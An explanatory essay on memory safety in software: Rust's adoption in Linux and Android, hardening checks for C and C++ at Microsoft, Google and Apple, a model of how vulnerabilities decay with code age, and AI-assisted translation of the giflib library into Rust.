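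Critics object that Rust does not stop logic errors. They are correct, and the people in charge of Linux say the same. Campos Ortiz (2026), in *Linus Torvalds, creador de Linux, advierte sobre los límites de Rust*, quotes Torvalds warning in December 2026 not to assume that Rust can fix every error. Kroah-Hartman says Rust is "not a silver bullet". But C does not stop logic errors either, so the objection is a reason to expect less from Rust, not to prefer C. Rust also catches some mistakes that have nothing to do with invalid memory. One of Kroah-Hartman's examples was C code that took a lock and did not release it when something went wrong. Rust normally releases a lock automatically when the code holding it finishes.

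### Making C++ safer instead

When the NSA advised organisations to move to memory-safe languages, Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, objected that the agency had grouped the language with C and ignored decades of improvement. Modern C++ has lists that store their own length and pointers that free memory automatically. Stroustrup proposed going further with profiles, which are sets of rules that a programmer turns on for a piece of code and the compiler enforces. A profile might ban pointer arithmetic or require a check on every list index.

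The appeal of making C++ safer is that programmers could keep their language, tools and existing code. Programmers will not rewrite billions of lines of C++ in Rust soon, so making that code partly safer could prevent more attacks than making only new code fully safe.

Gaynor's answer to the first half of this argument is that the teams that did most to develop modern C++ habits were building browsers and operating systems, where memory errors still remained common. This is strong evidence against relying on good habits, but weaker evidence against profiles, because a compiler enforces rules even when the programmer forgets them.

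Use-after-frees are the main difficulty for profiles. To rule them out, a compiler needs to determine how long each pointer stays valid, and ordinary C++ code often lacks that information. Rust programmers write it down where the compiler cannot infer it. C++ programmers would have to either add similar annotations to their old code, which begins to resemble the rewrite they hoped to avoid, or accept that the compiler will miss some cases. TrapC, the extension to C that Hackaday describes, has the same problem. The language is meant to manage pointer lifetimes, but its white paper leaves the method to whoever builds the compiler.

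### Pride, cost and sunk skill

Pride can explain only part of the delay in Linux. Rust 1.0 appeared in 2015, Gaynor and Thomas made their case for using it in the kernel in a 2019 talk, and Torvalds merged the first Rust code in 2022. That is fast for a project that had refused C++ throughout its history. The compilers were unfinished from the 2019 talk until the experiment ended in 2025, which would have delayed Rust even if every maintainer had welcomed it.

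Pride and concern about maintenance work should lead to different behaviour. A maintainer who cares only about the work should relent when somebody else offers to do it, and Hellwig did not. He may have refused out of pride or attachment to a code base in one language. He may also have made a sensible guess about how long volunteers stay, and that guess had some support, so the episode does not show which reason he had.

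The skill developers have already built up in C probably matters more than either side's rhetoric suggests, and it is difficult to separate from pride. A maintainer with 30 years of C experience becomes a beginner again when Rust arrives, but is still responsible for the result. Even Torvalds, who normally resolves conflicts between sets of changes himself, relies on other people's solutions for Rust code because he is less confident of his own abilities, Corbet reports. Someone with less authority might find such doubts much harder to admit.

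The same calculation discouraged people from learning Rust. In a 2024 survey cited by DevClass, Rust developers' biggest worry about the language's future was that too few companies used it. A permanent place in Linux makes Rust a safer choice. At the summit, Airlie argued that dropping the experimental label would help developers get resources from their employers, and Ojeda hoped that companies would now give their kernel programmers time to learn Rust.

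Kroah-Hartman is the clearest case of a senior C developer who changed his mind, and statistics do not seem to have prompted the change. In Slashdot's *Rust Will Help Linux Succeed and Makes Coding Fun, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* (2026), he recalls that when a friend first recommended Rust, he answered, "What? No, C is great." The friend's argument was that Rust made programming fun again. By the time of the summit, Kroah-Hartman could point to working drivers, and Ojeda could point to phones. These examples addressed doubts that vulnerability counts could not, such as whether Rust would work inside the kernel.

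Other maintainers may never have changed their minds, and after Torvalds's rule they did not have to. Before the rule, one unconvinced maintainer could hold up every Rust driver that needed a particular C function. The drivers that impressed people in Tokyo depended on Rust wrappers around such functions, so the rule probably helped produce the evidence that later justified it.

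## Turning safety checks on by default in C and C++

In 1963, about a decade before C existed, the small British computer maker Elliott Brothers delivered a compiler for the language Algol 60 that guarded against out-of-bounds accesses. Whenever a compiled program used an item number in an array (a numbered list), it first checked the number against the array's limits. Tony Hoare, who designed the compiler, described what happened next in his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (Hoare, 1980). Years later, the firm asked customers whether they wanted an option to turn the checks off in production to save time. They unanimously said no, because they knew how often such errors happened in production and how disastrous a missed one could be.

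These customers did not want every rule to be strict. Hoare also recalls passing on their request to relax Algol's rule that programmers must declare every variable. Declaring variables took them effort, whereas the compiler added the array checks itself, using only computer time. Many of them presumably ran their own programs too, so they would have suffered from any wrong answers themselves.

### A safe default that Microsoft reversed

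In C, a pointer to an array does not carry the array's length, so the compiler often cannot check whether an item number falls within the array. The C++ standard library provides lists and strings that store their length, but most of their operations, including ordinary indexing, have traditionally not checked it. Dionne, Rebert and colleagues (2025) call C++ the outlier among modern languages for this reason in *Hardening the C++ Standard Library at massive scale*. Checks were often available, but programmers had to ask for them.

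In Visual Studio 2008, Microsoft's C++ library checked certain accesses by default, even in release builds, the versions compiled for customers rather than for testing. One programmer benchmarked the checks and called the slowdowns "disheartening" in *High Cost of MS "Safe" STL for Release Builds*, a post to the mailing list for the Boost C++ libraries. Preshing (2011) warned that programmers who turned the checks off had to do so in every source file that used the library, including other people's, or the program would crash.

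Microsoft turned the checks off by default in the 2010 version. *Inexplicable speed benefit when using Visual C++ 2010* (2010), another post to the Boost list, quotes the announcement by Microsoft's Stephan Lavavej, which ends "And there was much rejoicing." One of Preshing's guesses at the reason was that Windows had begun to randomise each program's memory layout. If so, Microsoft replaced a check with a mitigation that attackers can get around. Microsoft's documentation page for the setting, *_SECURE_SCL*, still lists the checks as on in debug builds and off in retail ones.

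The programmers who rejoiced could measure the lost speed themselves, but a missed error would mostly harm their software's users, who were not on the mailing list.

### What a bounds check does and what it costs

Suppose a program accesses item number *i* in a list of ten. Programmers count from zero, so the valid numbers are 0 to 9. With a check, the processor first compares *i* with the list's length. If *i* is 10 or more, it jumps to an instruction that stops the program. Otherwise, it works out the item's address and reads or writes there as usual.

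*Adopting -fbounds-safety in practice* (Olsson and Stefanski, 2025) shows a typical mistake that bounds checking catches. A C function fills a list with a loop that runs while *i* is less than or equal to the number of items, which is one step too many. On a ten-item list, the last step would write an eleventh item, but the check stops the program first.

A check that runs on every access can still slow a program down very little. Suppose a loop that adds up a list needs four instructions per item without checks and six with them. If every instruction took equally long, the loop would take 50 percent longer. But if the program spends only 2 percent of its time in such loops, the whole program slows down by 1 percent. If the compiler can then remove three quarters of the checks, the slowdown falls to 0.25 percent.

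A compiler can remove a check if it can prove that the check will never fail. If a loop starts at zero and stops before the list's length, and nothing inside it changes the list, every item number is valid. The compiler also needs only one check when a program uses the same item twice in a row. It can't remove the check if the number comes straight from a file or a network message, but those checks matter most because an attacker can choose the number.

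Benchmarks made up mostly of tight loops therefore overstate how much the checks slow ordinary programs. Microsoft's critics measured a real slowdown, but one close to the worst case.

### Google's hardened library

The best evidence about ordinary programs comes from Google. The C++ standard library from LLVM, the open-source project behind the Clang compiler, has a hardened mode in which common operations check that they stay within bounds. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports that the company turned this mode on in Chrome in 2022 and later made it the default on its servers, including those for Search, Gmail and YouTube.

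The checks slowed Google's services by an average of 0.30 percent, down from 0.35 percent before engineers found and removed one unnecessary check. Across 100,000 machines, a 0.30 percent slowdown would take about 300 more machines to offset, and Google says the change took a substantial commitment of computing resources. In a handful of places where speed mattered most, programmers still used unchecked accesses, which Google reviewed individually.

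Google first turned the checks on in its tests, where engineers found and fixed hundreds of unnoticed bugs. They then ran the checks in pre-production systems and extended them to live services over several months. In all, the checks exposed more than 1,000 bugs, some of them over ten years old, and Google expected them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google's security staff played the attackers.

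Google also reports a 30 percent fall in segmentation faults, crashes that occur when a program tries to use memory the operating system has not given it. Google attributes the fall to the bugs its engineers fixed. However, a program that fails a bounds check normally stops with a different kind of error, so some of these crashes may now be counted under that error instead. Google gives no figure for crashes of all kinds.

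### Apple's bounds checks for C

C needs more work because programmers have to tell the compiler how long each array is. Apple's -fbounds-safety extension lets them annotate a pointer with the name of the variable that holds its item count. The compiler then adds bounds checks. It rejects code that indexes a pointer of unknown length or moves a pointer without updating its count.

To reduce the work, the compiler automatically tracks the limits of pointers used only inside a function. It stores the start and end of the permitted memory alongside each pointer, which makes the pointer three times as large. By default, it does not do this for pointers passed between functions, because older code compiled without the extension uses pointers of the usual size.

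Olsson and Stefanski report that in 2023 the extension slowed programs in two sets of benchmarks by an average of 5.1 percent, with results ranging from 1 percent faster to 29 percent slower. It slowed real audio software by about 1 percent. Na and Dionne (2026), in *Eliminate bounds safety vulnerabilities in C and C++*, report that in 93 percent of tests on the networking code in Apple's kernel, any slowdown was too small to distinguish from measurement noise, and in the rest it stayed below 2 percent. They also describe a flaw in a widely used audio library that could let attackers take over a device without its owner doing anything. The checks stopped the attack on Apple's platforms.

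Labour is the bigger obstacle. Apple's engineers needed about an hour to annotate every 2,000 lines of C. At that rate, 100 million lines would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of one person's full-time work. In *Eliminating Entire Classes of Memory Safety Vulnerabilities in C and C++*, Coughlin (2025) compares this with another Apple protection, which sets new variables to zero so that they don't expose old data. It required very little work from programmers, and Apple applied it to hundreds of millions of lines, compared with only millions for the annotated C code.

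### Memory tags in the iPhone

Bounds checks don't prevent use-after-frees. Memory tagging addresses both out-of-bounds accesses and use-after-frees, and a program can use it without new annotations. Arm, whose processor designs most phones use, published a version in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how Apple worked with Arm on a stronger version and built it into the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, released in September 2025.

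When a program requests memory, a component called the allocator provides a block with a secret tag and a pointer carrying the same tag. The processor compares the two tags on each access. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a write that runs past the end of one block into the next causes a mismatch, and the operating system can stop the program. The allocator changes the tag when it reuses a freed block, so an old pointer no longer matches.

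Arm's design also allowed a mode that reports mismatches after a delay, but Apple rejected it because an attacker could exploit the delay. Checking immediately is harder without slowing the phone, so Apple devoted extra chip area and memory to it and used tags only where its allocators could not separate blocks by other means.

Apple's attack team tried to make real spyware attacks from the previous three years work against the new system, but could not rebuild any of them, even by substituting new bugs. This is impressive, but Apple was testing its own product against attacks it knew about. The company also concedes that the system does not stop some errors, such as an overflow from one part of a memory block into another.

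### Who chose each default

Apple turned memory tagging on by default for the iPhone's kernel and more than 70 other processes. Google had offered memory tagging on Android a year earlier, but only to people who joined a programme for users at high risk. Developers of other iPhone apps must still turn tagging on themselves.

| Protection | Who chose the default | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
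| Elliott's Algol checks | Compiler maker | On | Nobody |
| Microsoft's checks in release builds | Compiler maker | On in 2008, off from 2010 | Programmers |
| LLVM's hardened C++ library | LLVM project | Off | Companies that distribute the library, then programmers |
| The same library on Google's servers | Google, which runs the servers | On | A very small number of components opted out |
| Memory tags on new iPhones | Apple, which owns the platform | On for the kernel and over 70 processes, off for other companies' apps | App makers can turn them on |

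Google and Apple had reasons, which Microsoft's compiler team lacked, to accept the drawbacks of default checks. Google runs the servers and Apple sells the phones that an attacker would break into. Both could also change a lot of code with one decision. According to Yasuda (2025), Google has around a billion lines of C++, written by about ten thousand developers. If Google had only advised developers to use the checks, it would have had to persuade thousands of teams to get the same result.

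Advice also fails to reach many programmers. In *Hardening mode for the compiler*, Ballman, shafik and colleagues propose a single hardened mode for Clang. They write that Clang's existing protections are scattered and poorly documented, and that the online guides ask too much of users. One participant in the discussion that followed pointed out that many C++ developers hardly ever deal with the compiler directly and just press a button in their editor. Those who do read the guides and turn on the protections are probably more careful than average, so the code that most needs checks is the least likely to get them.

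But people keep a default only if they can tolerate it, as Microsoft found. GCC has an option that turns on a bundle of protections. A participant in the Clang discussion said Linux distributors hesitate to adopt it because they cannot leave out individual parts. If one protection stops a program from compiling, people turn off the whole bundle. Varlamov and Dionne (2025), in *Standard library hardening*, drew a similar lesson from their work on LLVM's library, where a few low-overhead checks in wide use did far more good than a thorough set that few people enabled.

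The new C++ standard, C++26, includes their proposal, but each compiler maker decides whether to provide a hardened library. LLVM's *Hardening Modes* still lists no checks as the default, and Apple's Xcode, the program most iPhone developers use, offers hardening as a setting. C++26 goes further with variables that a programmer forgot to give a value. Reading one used to be undefined behaviour, meaning the standard allowed the program to do anything. According to Herb Sutter, who led the C++ standards committee for many years, that category of vulnerability disappears when programmers recompile their code as C++26.

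In May 2026, Microsoft's *Segment Heap support for C++ projects in Visual Studio* (2026) announced a smaller change. New C++ projects would use an allocator with stronger protection against common memory errors, while existing projects would keep their old setting until someone changed it. This avoids surprising anyone, but it leaves out old code, where most undiscovered errors are likely to be. Makers of coding agents face a similar choice when they decide whether a person or a classifier approves actions by default.

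### Crashes and missed errors

Bounds checks and memory tags leave the bug in the program but turn silent corruption into a crash, which can also cause harm. An attacker who can trigger the crash can repeatedly take a server offline, and a medical device that stops may be more dangerous than one that briefly shows a wrong number.

For most software the crash is still the better outcome, as Gaynor argued about memory-safe languages, and it shows engineers where the mistake is. Android's default allocator, Scudo, would have turned an overflow in unsafe Rust into a crash if the code had reached users. Organisations worried about sudden failures can use an LLVM setting that records a failed check and lets the program continue. The LLVM project recommends this only while a team is adopting the checks, because the program may go on to corrupt memory.

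A stronger objection is that the checks miss some errors. Even LLVM's hardened library usually does not check iterators, which mark a position in a list and move along it. An iterator generally does not store the list's limits, and adding them would change its layout in memory, so separately compiled parts of a program might no longer work together. The library also can't check code that uses plain pointers instead of its lists.

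Google found that spatial errors accounted for 40 percent of the memory-safety exploits attackers were known to have used between 2014 and 2023, although it could not classify 11 percent of the vulnerabilities. Perfect bounds checking would therefore have stopped at most about half of the exploits. Tags cover some of the rest, but only on hardware that supports them. Coughlin says Apple has no strong ideas for making C and C++ safe when several parts of a program use the same data at once. Both companies are hardening their old code while moving new code to memory-safe languages.

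## How Android moved to memory-safe code

Around 2019, Google's Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages while leaving most of its existing C and C++ in place. Over the next five years, the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities reported in Android each year fell by about 84 percent, even though most of the code was still in C and C++. Google attributes much of the fall to the change in new code. If that is right, an organisation can remove most of the danger without rewriting all its old code, which many programmers thought impossible.

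### Safe languages for new code

Android already used Java for most of the functions that apps can call. Its lower layers needed a language with the speed and control of C++, and Android 12, released in 2021, let developers use Rust for them. According to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), the goal was to shift new development to memory-safe languages over time, not to convert existing code. Android 13 was the first release in which most of the new code was in memory-safe languages. Rust made up about 21 percent of its new native code (C, C++ and Rust). The Rust code included the components that store cryptographic keys and handle ultra-wideband radio.

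Android's new Rust code has to call its older C++ code, so Google paid for tools that connect the two languages and gave the Rust Foundation a million dollars for the same purpose. Google also employs most of the programmers who write the Rust and the C++. An Android team is therefore less likely than the Rust for Linux developers to depend on a maintainer who doesn't want to work with a second language.

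Google made an exception for Binder, the kernel driver that carries messages between Android programs, and wrote a new version in Rust. *Setting up Binder for the future* says, "We're generally not proponents of rewrites". But nearly every program on the phone, including sandboxed ones, can send messages through Binder, so a flaw there is valuable to attackers even if the code is old.

### Why the total falls without a rewrite

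In September 2024, Google explained why it expected this strategy to work. Developers continually find and fix vulnerabilities, so code that has been in use for years has fewer left than code written last month. If new code stops adding memory errors, routine fixes gradually reduce the number in the old code.

Suppose developers are equally likely to find any given vulnerability in the coming year, however old it is. The number left in a piece of code then falls exponentially:

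N(t) = N(0) × e^(−t/L)

Here N(0) is the number of vulnerabilities in the code when it is new, t is the code's age, and L is the average time a vulnerability survives. Google's simulation used 2.5 years for L. With that value, half the vulnerabilities are gone after about 1.7 years, and new code has 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code.

Google also drew on *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), which estimated the lifetimes of more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C and C++. Vulnerabilities lasted 4.1 years on average, with project averages ranging from about two years in Chromium to almost nine in Tcpdump, a tool that records network traffic. An exponential curve fitted all but the longest lifetimes well. If lifetimes follow such a curve with an average of 4.1 years, new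 code has only 3.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code.

Suppose a C program contains 270 memory-safety vulnerabilities. Each year its developers fix a third of them, roughly what a 2.5-year average lifetime implies, and add 90 more in new code, so the total stays at 270. If they then write more of their new code in Rust each year, their new C code adds fewer vulnerabilities than they fix, and the total falls.

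| Year | Vulnerabilities at the start | Fixed | Added in new C code | Vulnerabilities at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 90 | 60 | 240 |
| 2 | 240 | 80 | 50 | 210 |
| 3 | 210 | 70 | 40 | 180 |
| 4 | 180 | 60 | 30 | 150 |
| 5 | 150 | 50 | 20 | 120 |

Nobody has rewritten any old code, and the program contains more C than it did at the start. Google's simulation had the same outcome, with a code base that doubled every six years and new development that took ten years to move to memory-safe code.

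The model also gives programmers a reason to use Rust for new code before rewriting old code. If five-year-old code has about a seventh as many vulnerabilities per line as new code, writing 1,000 new lines in Rust prevents about seven times as many vulnerabilities as rewriting 1,000 five-year-old lines removes. A rewrite can also bring back bugs that programmers had already fixed, as Mozilla's did.

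### Doubts about the decay model

Vulnerabilities become rarer as code ages because people find them, so the rate of decline depends on how hard people look and how good their tools are.

Shi, Zou and colleagues found independent evidence that software improves with age. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, they report that Firefox and the operating system OpenBSD became less vulnerable over the years, but their developers were not necessarily writing safer code. This fits Google's argument, since it suggests that the gains came from fixing old mistakes rather than making fewer new ones.

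Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the average age of the vulnerabilities developers fixed was rising by about 43 days a year. They think developers were probably adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fixed them. If developers had been adding few new flaws and working through a backlog of old ones, the mix of ages should have shifted towards old flaws, but it kept its exponential shape.

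A more serious problem is that researchers can measure the lifetimes only of vulnerabilities that have been found. If old code contains flaws that no existing tool can detect, the average omits them and the code looks safer than it is. Four of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities in the study's hand-checked data were memory errors that had been in the Linux kernel for over 13 years. A fuzzer found two of them in the kernel's USB drivers, two years after people using the same tool had reported a batch of flaws there.

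In 2026, AI tools put the model to a harder test. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian news report, cites figures published by Kroah-Hartman showing that Linux kernel developers fixed about 500 CVEs per release up to version 6.19, more than 1,000 in 7.0 and more than 1,500 in 7.2. He confirmed that these were flaws fixed in each release, not new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that maintainers felt "completely overwhelmed".

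If many of these flaws are old, the kernel's older code was less safe than earlier data on flaw lifetimes suggested. There would still be as much reason to write new code in memory-safe languages, but less reason to leave old code alone, because attackers can search it with the same tools.

### The results on Android

Google has reported both the share and the number of Android's vulnerabilities that were memory errors.

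| Year | Share of vulnerabilities | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 36% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36, projected from 27 by September |

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the share had dropped below 20 percent for the first time, but did not give the exact figure.

Dividing each year's count of memory errors by their share of all vulnerabilities gives a total of about 293 vulnerabilities in 2019 and 150 in 2024. Other vulnerabilities therefore rose from about 70 to 114, while memory errors fell by 187. Most of the change in the share came from this fall in memory errors. Their count rose slightly in 2023, when Google received unusually many reports.

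It is harder to tell how much of the fall Rust caused. About three quarters of it had happened by 2022, when Rust had been in only two Android releases and almost four fifths of new native code was still in C or C++. New code in Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, may have contributed more than Rust in those years.

The yearly count also fell suspiciously fast, by a factor of 6.2 between 2019 and 2024. Under the decay model, with a 2.5-year average lifetime, it would fall by a factor of 7.4 over five years if developers stopped adding memory errors completely. Android's developers kept writing C and C++ throughout, so the change of language probably wasn't the only cause.

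Google says the results were better than its simulation predicted and suggests that work on the older code may have helped. It had introduced Scudo, added tools that detect memory errors on phones, and expanded its fuzzing. The tighter sandbox around Android's media code could also have lowered the count by making some bugs less severe, because Google's figures include only high and critical vulnerabilities.

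Google replies that other projects adopted the same tools without a comparable change in their vulnerabilities. The argument is reasonable, but Google does not name the projects or give their figures. The safest conclusion is that memory-safe languages caused a substantial part of the fall, and probably a growing part as Rust replaced C++ in new code.

### The near-miss in CrabbyAVIF

In 2022, nobody had found a memory-safety vulnerability in Android's Rust code. The first, CVE-2025-48530, was in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes AVIF images. A mistake in unsafe Rust allowed the library to write past the end of a buffer. The Hacker News reports that the flaw had a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 and could have let a remote attacker run code on the phone. Google found and fixed it before the code reached a public release.

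Even if Google had released the code, Scudo would have prevented an attack. When a program asks for a large block of memory, this allocator places a guard page on either side, a stretch of memory that nothing may read or write. The CrabbyAVIF flaw was a linear overflow, which writes each byte directly after the last, so the program would have hit the guard page and crashed before the overflow reached any other data. Guard pages, unlike a shuffled memory layout, do not depend on luck or on a secret that an attacker might discover.

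The crash also helped Google find the bug, but the engineers were slowed down because the crash report did not make clear that an overflow had caused it. They have since corrected the report and are preparing a training course on unsafe Rust. They are also trying to make Scudo mandatory, because some Android devices do not use it.

### One flaw in five million lines

Vander Stoep used the near-miss to compare Rust's vulnerability density with that of C and C++. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust and one known memory-safety vulnerability in that code, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million lines. The difference is a factor of about 5,000, which Google reported more cautiously as "more than 1000x".

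A rate estimated from a single flaw is very uncertain. The usual 95 percent confidence interval extends up to an average of 5.6 discoverable flaws in code of that size, or about 1.1 per million lines. With that average, one or no flaws would turn up by chance about 2.5 percent of the time. Even then, the density for C and C++ would be about 900 times higher, so chance cannot explain the gap.

A like-for-like comparison is harder. In 2022, Google reported more than one vulnerability per thousand lines in "many" of its C and C++ components, such as media, Bluetooth and NFC. These components process untrusted data, and attackers and researchers have studied them for years. Other C and C++ code may be much safer. Android has more than 5 million lines of C and C++, and at one vulnerability per thousand lines, 5 million lines alone would contain 5,000, or 22 years' worth at the 2019 rate. Google's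 figure may include many flaws that never appeared in a security bulletin, but it could easily be too high for Android as a whole.

People have also had less time to search the Rust code. Android had 1.5 million lines of Rust in late 2022, so most of the 5 million were less than three years old when Vander Stoep made the comparison. Under the decay model, developers find about a third of the vulnerabilities in a piece of code in its first year. Google's evidence therefore doesn't firmly establish a factor of 1,000, but the difference is very large even on cautious assumptions. If the true density in Rust is three times the upper limit, or 3.3 vulnerabilities per million lines, and the average for C and C++ is only 100 per million, C and C++ still have about 30 times the density.

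The choice of projects and programmers could account for some of the thirtyfold difference. Android's developers used Rust mostly for new components, which they could design with modern attacks in mind, and the first people to learn Rust may have been unusually careful. However, some of the Rust code does the same kind of risky work as the old C++, such as decoding images and handling radio signals, and carefulness alone is unlikely to produce such a large difference.

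About 4 percent of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. At Google's rate for C and C++, those lines would contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe Rust has fewer because most of the compiler's checks still apply inside the blocks, programmers keep the blocks small, and reviewers pay them special attention. The ultra-wideband code had two unsafe operations in 2022, and extra attention to them helped Google find a possible race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of two tasks runs first.

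Reporting habits probably make Rust look worse than it is. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, warns against simply comparing the number of reported memory-safety vulnerabilities in Rust and C/C++, because programmers treat potential memory errors differently. If a caller gives a C function the wrong length and corrupts memory, programmers often blame the caller. If a safe Rust function allows the same thing, they consider the function itself faulty, even if no real program misuses it.

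The count of one soon went out of date. The Linux kernel's first Rust CVE, in December 2025, was in the new Binder driver. A comment on an unsafe block explained why removing an item from a list was safe, but it did not account for another task using the list at the same time. Like Kroah-Hartman, It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* described a crash as the worst outcome, but OSV's database entry *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) lists a severity of 7.8, based on the assumption that an attacker could also read and change data.

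A second Binder flaw followed in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43434* describes how the driver could mistake a new region of memory for an old one at the same address. An attacker already running code on the device could then write to pages that should be read-only, and might gain higher privileges by combining this flaw with another.

Adding both flaws to the near-miss gives three in 5 million lines, not counting Binder's own lines. The upper limit rises to about 1.75 flaws per million lines, and Google's figure for C and C++ is still about 570 times higher. But both new flaws were in a single driver, which suggests that the risk is concentrated in code that shares memory between tasks and deals directly with the kernel.

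### Whether security or speed persuaded engineers

Vander Stoep also compared how quickly Android's developers delivered changes in Rust and C++. Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 percent less time in review. Developers also rolled back (undid after accepting) medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. A rollback can delay other teams and lead to an investigation, so fewer rollbacks may be the most valuable of the three improvements.

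Google compared Rust and C++ changes within the same size categories and counted only those by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. Differences in programmer skill are therefore less likely to explain the results. But a C++ change is more likely to affect an old component that much other code depends on, and such changes might go wrong more often in any language. A stronger test would compare Rust and C++ changes made by the same programmers in components of similar age.

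Google also left out the actual rollback rates. A fourfold reduction would prevent three rollbacks in every 100 changes if developers had to undo 4 percent of C++ changes, but only three in every 1,000 if they had to undo 0.4 percent.

Vander Stoep says Google chose Rust for security and calls its effect on delivery the biggest surprise. The delivery comparison starts in 2023, when Android already had well over a million lines of Rust, so faster delivery cannot have been the original reason for adopting it.

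Individual engineers may have had other motives. In a 2022 survey, Google's programmers said that Rust code was easier to review and more likely to be correct. Both qualities improve security, but they also make a programmer's work easier. Kroah-Hartman's friend similarly recommended Rust because it was fun. By 2025, Android's own developers were adding slightly more net lines of Rust than of C++.

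Memory-safe code can also make the product itself more efficient. Google often isolates risky C++ code in a separate process, which takes memory and slows communication. Because the ultra-wideband code was in Rust, Google could run it inside an existing process and save several megabytes of memory. Security probably persuaded the company to make the change, and easier work gave engineers a reason to continue once they had learned the language. Permission prompts for AI agents are also a safeguard, but they don't make work easier, since each one interrupts it.

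### Android in 2026

Google has extended its use of Rust to parts of the phone that were previously hard to protect. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* reports that in April 2026 Google announced a Rust component for the Pixel 10's modem, the chip that connects the phone to the mobile network. The component reads replies from the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. An attacker might be able to send the phone a malicious reply, so this code is a sensible place to start.

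Meanwhile, the number of fixes has grown. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes a monthly update with about ten times as many fixes as the monthly average in 2022. AI bug finding may explain part of the increase, but the total does not show how many of the flaws were memory errors.

RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) reports 85 more fixes in December and singles out three flaws that could let an attacker run code without the phone's owner doing anything. One is an out-of-bounds write in a decoder for MPEG-2, a 1990s video format, another corrupts memory in the system that handles calls over mobile data, and the third is an integer overflow. Memory errors are therefore still among Android's most dangerous flaws, as they were in 2022.

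Researchers have also started using AI to search Rust itself for flaws. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several memory errors that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found in the library most Rust programs rely on. Some could affect a program with no unsafe code of its own, because the library's safe functions use unsafe code internally. In one recurring pattern, the library's unsafe code worked correctly only if other code did not panic (Rust's term for stopping on an error). A panic at the wrong moment can leave data half-updated, and the program may then free the same memory twice. Android counted one flaw in its Rust code before this search, so researchers will probably find more, even if programmers are no less careful than before.

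## Rewriting old code with AI in 2026

Google could leave most of Android's old C and C++ in place because flaws in that code were becoming rarer, but it also had little choice, since translating code by hand is slow. The programmers in Gaynor's depression stage despaired of ever rewriting a trillion lines. In 2025, Bradley and Sastry proposed in *The Great Refactor* that AI could cheaply translate widely used open-source libraries into Rust.

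A year later, people had started to publish what these translations cost. Translating Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, took about $165,000 of AI use, or 31 cents per line of the original. Somebody who translated curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, reported spending $8,600, or about 5 cents a line. At those rates, translating a trillion lines would cost roughly $50 billion to $300 billion, which an industry could conceivably spend over a decade or two. The resulting code would pass whatever tests already exist, but it might still not be safe to rely on.

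### How Google translated giflib

giflib is a C library that reads and writes GIF images. Programs use it to open files from strangers, so a memory error in it is useful to attackers. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the giflib rewrite as a way to deal with dependencies, the outside libraries that a company's software relies on.

According to the Taiwanese news report *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026), two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, gave the library's roughly 3,000 lines of C to Google's model Gemini and asked for equivalent Rust. They kept the original definitions that other programs use to call the library, so that existing C programs could switch to the new version.

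Gemini's first attempt needed human corrections, mainly to pointer ownership and lifetimes, especially where Rust and C exchange data. Translations can easily go wrong there because a C function can return a pointer to an image without the code showing which side should free the memory. If both sides free it, the program may corrupt its memory, and if neither does, the memory is never released. Rust's compiler can enforce the correct rule on the Rust side, but somebody has to find out what the C code requires.

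The finished version ran about as fast as the C one. Google had been decoding images inside operating-system sandboxes in case an attacker exploited a memory error. It now removed the sandboxes, which shortened the slowest responses. But code that exchanges pointers with C has to include some unsafe Rust, and a sandbox would no longer contain a mistake there.

### Differential fuzzing

An ordinary fuzzer looks for crashes, so it would usually miss a translation that produces the wrong output without crashing. A differential fuzzer gives the same input to the old program and the new one and compares the results. The old program's output serves as the expected answer, so nobody has to specify one in advance. If the results differ, at least one of the programs is probably wrong, and an engineer has to work out which.

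Google first compared the two versions of giflib on more than 30 million real GIF files and made sure that the decoded images matched bit for bit. If none differed at the end, then with 95 percent confidence, fewer than one in 10 million similar files would. Because attackers don't send similar files, Google also ran a fuzzer for six days, which made 200 million attempts.

The fuzzer exposed two faults in the original C. The library mishandled an unusual case when decompressing an image, and an earlier patch had introduced an out-of-bounds write. An outside researcher later reported the second fault, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26740* (2026), a catalogue entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity of 8.2 out of 10. By then, Google's production systems were running the Rust version, so the flaw did not affect them. The case also complicates the argument for leaving old code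 alone, since an old library can contain a recent mistake.

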